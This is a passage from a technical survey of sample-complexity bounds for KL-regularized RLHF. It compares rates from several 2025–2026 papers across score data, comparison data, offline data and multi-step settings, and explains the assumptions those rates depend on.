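By the covariance rule, the average of Δ under π_t rises at the rate η·Var_{π_t}(Δ). Hence

KL(π̂‖π*)/η = η ∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt ≤ (η/2) · max_t Var_{π_t}(Δ).

If the reward error is of order 1/√n under the policies on this path, its variance is of order 1/n and the shortfall is of order η/n. Zhao and colleagues obtain the same rate from a mean-value argument that gives η times the mean squared error at one point on the path.

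Only the variance of the reward error across responses to the same prompt matters. An error that raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally does not change the policy. This suits comparison data, which cannot reveal such an error.

Earlier analyses added the reward errors under π* and π̂. Each error is of order 1/√n, so the bound was too. The errors largely cancel, because π* maximises the penalised reward and small departures from it reduce that reward only to second order. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 0.6 and 0.4, the reference gives each probability 1/2, and η = 5. The optimal policy picks the better response with probability 0.731. If the reward model underestimates the difference in reward by 0.1, this probability falls to 0.622 and the penalised reward falls 0.0056 short of its maximum. Halving the error reduces the shortfall to 0.0013, about a quarter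 as much.

### How much data the bounds require

Zhao and colleagues first study raters who give numerical scores. Their bound depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. This coverage condition requires that, for any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference between them at any single response is at most D² times the average squared difference under the reference policy. When rewards are linear in d features, a suitable reference policy has D² of order d.

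The learner collects data in two rounds. It first scores responses from the reference policy until the reward error is at most 1/η everywhere, which takes about η²D² scores. It then computes an intermediate policy from this first estimate and scores responses from that. Every policy on the path from π* to π̂ is now within a factor of e⁴ of the intermediate policy, so a small error on the second batch implies a small variance along the path. For rewards of bounded size and up to logarithmic factors, a shortfall of ε requires

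max( η²D², η/ε )

scores. Coverage costs a fixed amount, whatever the target accuracy. With η = 10 and D² = 50, the first term is 5,000, and the second exceeds it only once ε is below 0.002. The proof also multiplies the first term by 128 and the logarithm of the effective number of candidate rewards.

The lower bound comes from M equally common prompts, each with two responses, one of which is better by an unknown margin c. After T scores, the learner has about T/M scores per prompt and cannot reliably detect margins much below √(M/T). Guessing loses about ηc²/8 per prompt when ηc is small, so the shortfall is of order ηM/T. When ηc is large, the loss grows only linearly in c. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of M·min(η/ε, 1/ε²) scores, so the η/ε rate applies only when ε is below roughly 1/η.

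A learner that has only data from the reference policy π₀ needs more samples when π₀ covers π* poorly, whatever the target accuracy ε. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts with A possible responses each and let C be the largest ratio of π* to π₀. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples, of order SAC·min(η/ε, 1/ε²) up to logarithms. For rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^η, which is 22,026 at η = 10. Their learner is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of responses it has rarely seen. They also quote a bound for a learner without this penalty, which contains the factor e^η itself.

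Learning rewards from comparisons introduces another exponential factor. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). The better response wins 99.3% of the time if the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% if they differ by 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two cases apart. For rewards between 0 and B, the bound of Zhao and colleagues grows by a factor of e^B, which is 148 at B = 5. Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their scale.

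Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, penalise the distance from several reference models, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The weighted sum of KL divergences equals the divergence from the normalised geometric mean of the references, plus a constant. The optimum is therefore again a Gibbs distribution, with that mean as its reference, and it excludes any response that even one reference model excludes. With N candidate reward functions, rewards between 0 and R_max, and a constant C that limits how far policies near the reference can exceed it, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

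shortfall ≤ 128·η·C·R_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(N/δ) / n.

Returning the reference policy without any training gives a shortfall of at most ηR_max²/8, by Hoeffding's lemma. The bound improves on this only when the number of comparisons n exceeds 1,024·C·e^(4R_max)·log(N/δ), whatever η is. With R_max = 1, C = 1, N = 100 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, that is about 425,000 comparisons. With the reversed penalty KL(π₀‖π), the proven rate is only 1/√n.

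### Tasks with many steps

The bounds above treat a response as one choice. A language model that uses tools or talks with a user makes many choices, and the learner may not know in advance how the environment will respond to each. Liu (2026) studies this problem in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, with K state–action pairs (a situation together with a possible next move) and an effective horizon of H steps. The rewards are known, and the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any move. The shortfall is again a KL divergence divided by η, now between the distributions of whole trajectories.

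Adding up the worst error at each step would give a factor of H⁴. Liu instead uses the fact that errors at successive steps are related, and finds that

K·H³·min( η/ε, 1/ε² )

samples are sufficient and necessary, up to constants and logarithms, when ε is small enough. (The paper writes β for 1/η.) The penalty therefore gives the faster rate without a worse dependence on the horizon.

For data collected in advance, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves a lower bound C times larger, where C measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. The matching upper bound requires η ≤ 0.71/H, a penalty so strong that the optimal policy makes no move more than about twice as likely as the reference does.

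| Source | Data | Samples for shortfall ε, up to constants and logarithms | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | scores, two rounds | max(η²D², η/ε) | reference covers the reward class |
| Zhao and colleagues | comparisons, two rounds | e^B·max(η²D², η/ε) | the same, and Bradley–Terry |
| Ji and colleagues | scores, reference data only | SAC·min(η/ε, 1/ε²) | finite sets of prompts and responses |
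| Aminian, Asadi and colleagues | comparisons | ηC·R_max²·e^(4R_max)/ε | finite list of candidate rewards |
| Liu, simulator | queries to a simulator | KH³·min(η/ε, 1/ε²) | known rewards |
| Liu, offline | data collected in advance | KCH³·η/ε | η ≤ 0.71/H |

How well reference data cover the optimal policy depends on whether outcomes are random. When a model writes text without interruption, outcomes are deterministic, because each new state is the text so far plus one token. For deterministic problems with at most H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no trajectory more than e^(ηH) times as likely as the reference does. At ηH = 0.5, an event with probability 0.01 under the optimal policy therefore has probability at least 0.006 under the reference. With random outcomes, Liu's offline analysis guarantees only a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable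 when ηH ≤ 1, although the proved minimum loss is much smaller than the loss this guarantee allows. Bounds that multiply likelihood ratios step by step are worse. One such bound, in Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 36,000 at H = 20 and ηH = 0.5.

### Assumptions that matter in practice

The second-order argument needs a small reward error under every policy on the path, including the learned one. A small average error on the reference data is not enough. In Liu's offline paper, a common response has reference probability 1/2 and succeeds 3/4 of the time, while many rare responses share the other half and succeed 1/2 of the time. If there are about as many rare responses as observations of this choice, the learner sees each about once. Many of them succeed on that one trial, so their estimated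 success rate is 100%. When the penalty is weak, a learner that uses these estimates directly puts at least half its probability on such responses, and its expected shortfall is at least 9% of the value of a success. The data cover the optimal policy well, and a pessimistic learner avoids the problem.

The table's bounds for learned rewards also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. If the best candidate has an error with standard deviation b under every policy on the path, the shortfall approaches ηb²/2 rather than zero as the learner collects more comparisons. With b = 0.1 and η = 10, this limit is 0.05.

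Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow for an imperfect reward model. They bound its average error on the policy's responses by its root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by the root mean square of the density ratio between the policy and those data. For example, if the policy produces only responses from a region that makes up 1% of the training data, in the same proportions as in the data, the factor is 10, and a training error of 0.05 allows an average error of up to 0.5. Their analysis also covers the common shortcut of clipping extreme log-ratios when estimating the KL penalty, which causes a mismatch that does not shrink with more data.

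Most of these bounds assume that training finds the exact Gibbs policy for the estimated reward, as Zhao and colleagues state explicitly. If training stops at another policy π, the shortfall becomes

KL(π‖π̂)/η + ( E_π[Δ] − E_{π̂}[Δ] ) + KL(π̂‖π*)/η,

averaged over prompts. To keep the first term at the order of η/n, the divergence between π and π̂ must be of order η²/n. With η = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 0.001 nats for a whole response.

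Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse gradient training but bound a different quantity, the gap in penalised reward between n training prompts and new ones. They assume that the reward is known and linear in fixed features, and their proof uses uniform stability. If the training prompts cover the features well enough, the gap is of order 1/√n. The total loss also includes an optimisation error, which after T steps is of order T^(−1/4) for full gradients and T^(−1/8) for stochastic ones. Ignoring constants, reducing the stochastic-gradient error to 0.1 takes 10⁸ steps.

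The η/n rate applies to the penalised reward, not the true reward. In the example with two responses, underestimating the difference by 0.1 lowers the expected true reward by 0.022. This is about four times the shortfall in penalised reward, because a smaller KL penalty offsets most of the loss. Halving the error only roughly halves the loss in true reward, to 0.010. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues accordingly prove a bound of order 1/√n for the difference in true reward between π* and π̂.

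Even π* does not maximise the true reward. If the best response has reference probability p, the expected reward of π* can be up to log(1/p)/η below the maximum. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ε with this bound requires η = log(1/p)/ε. The term η/ε then becomes log(1/p)/ε², so the advantage over learning without a penalty disappears. Liu's simulator paper reaches the same conclusion for problems with many steps.
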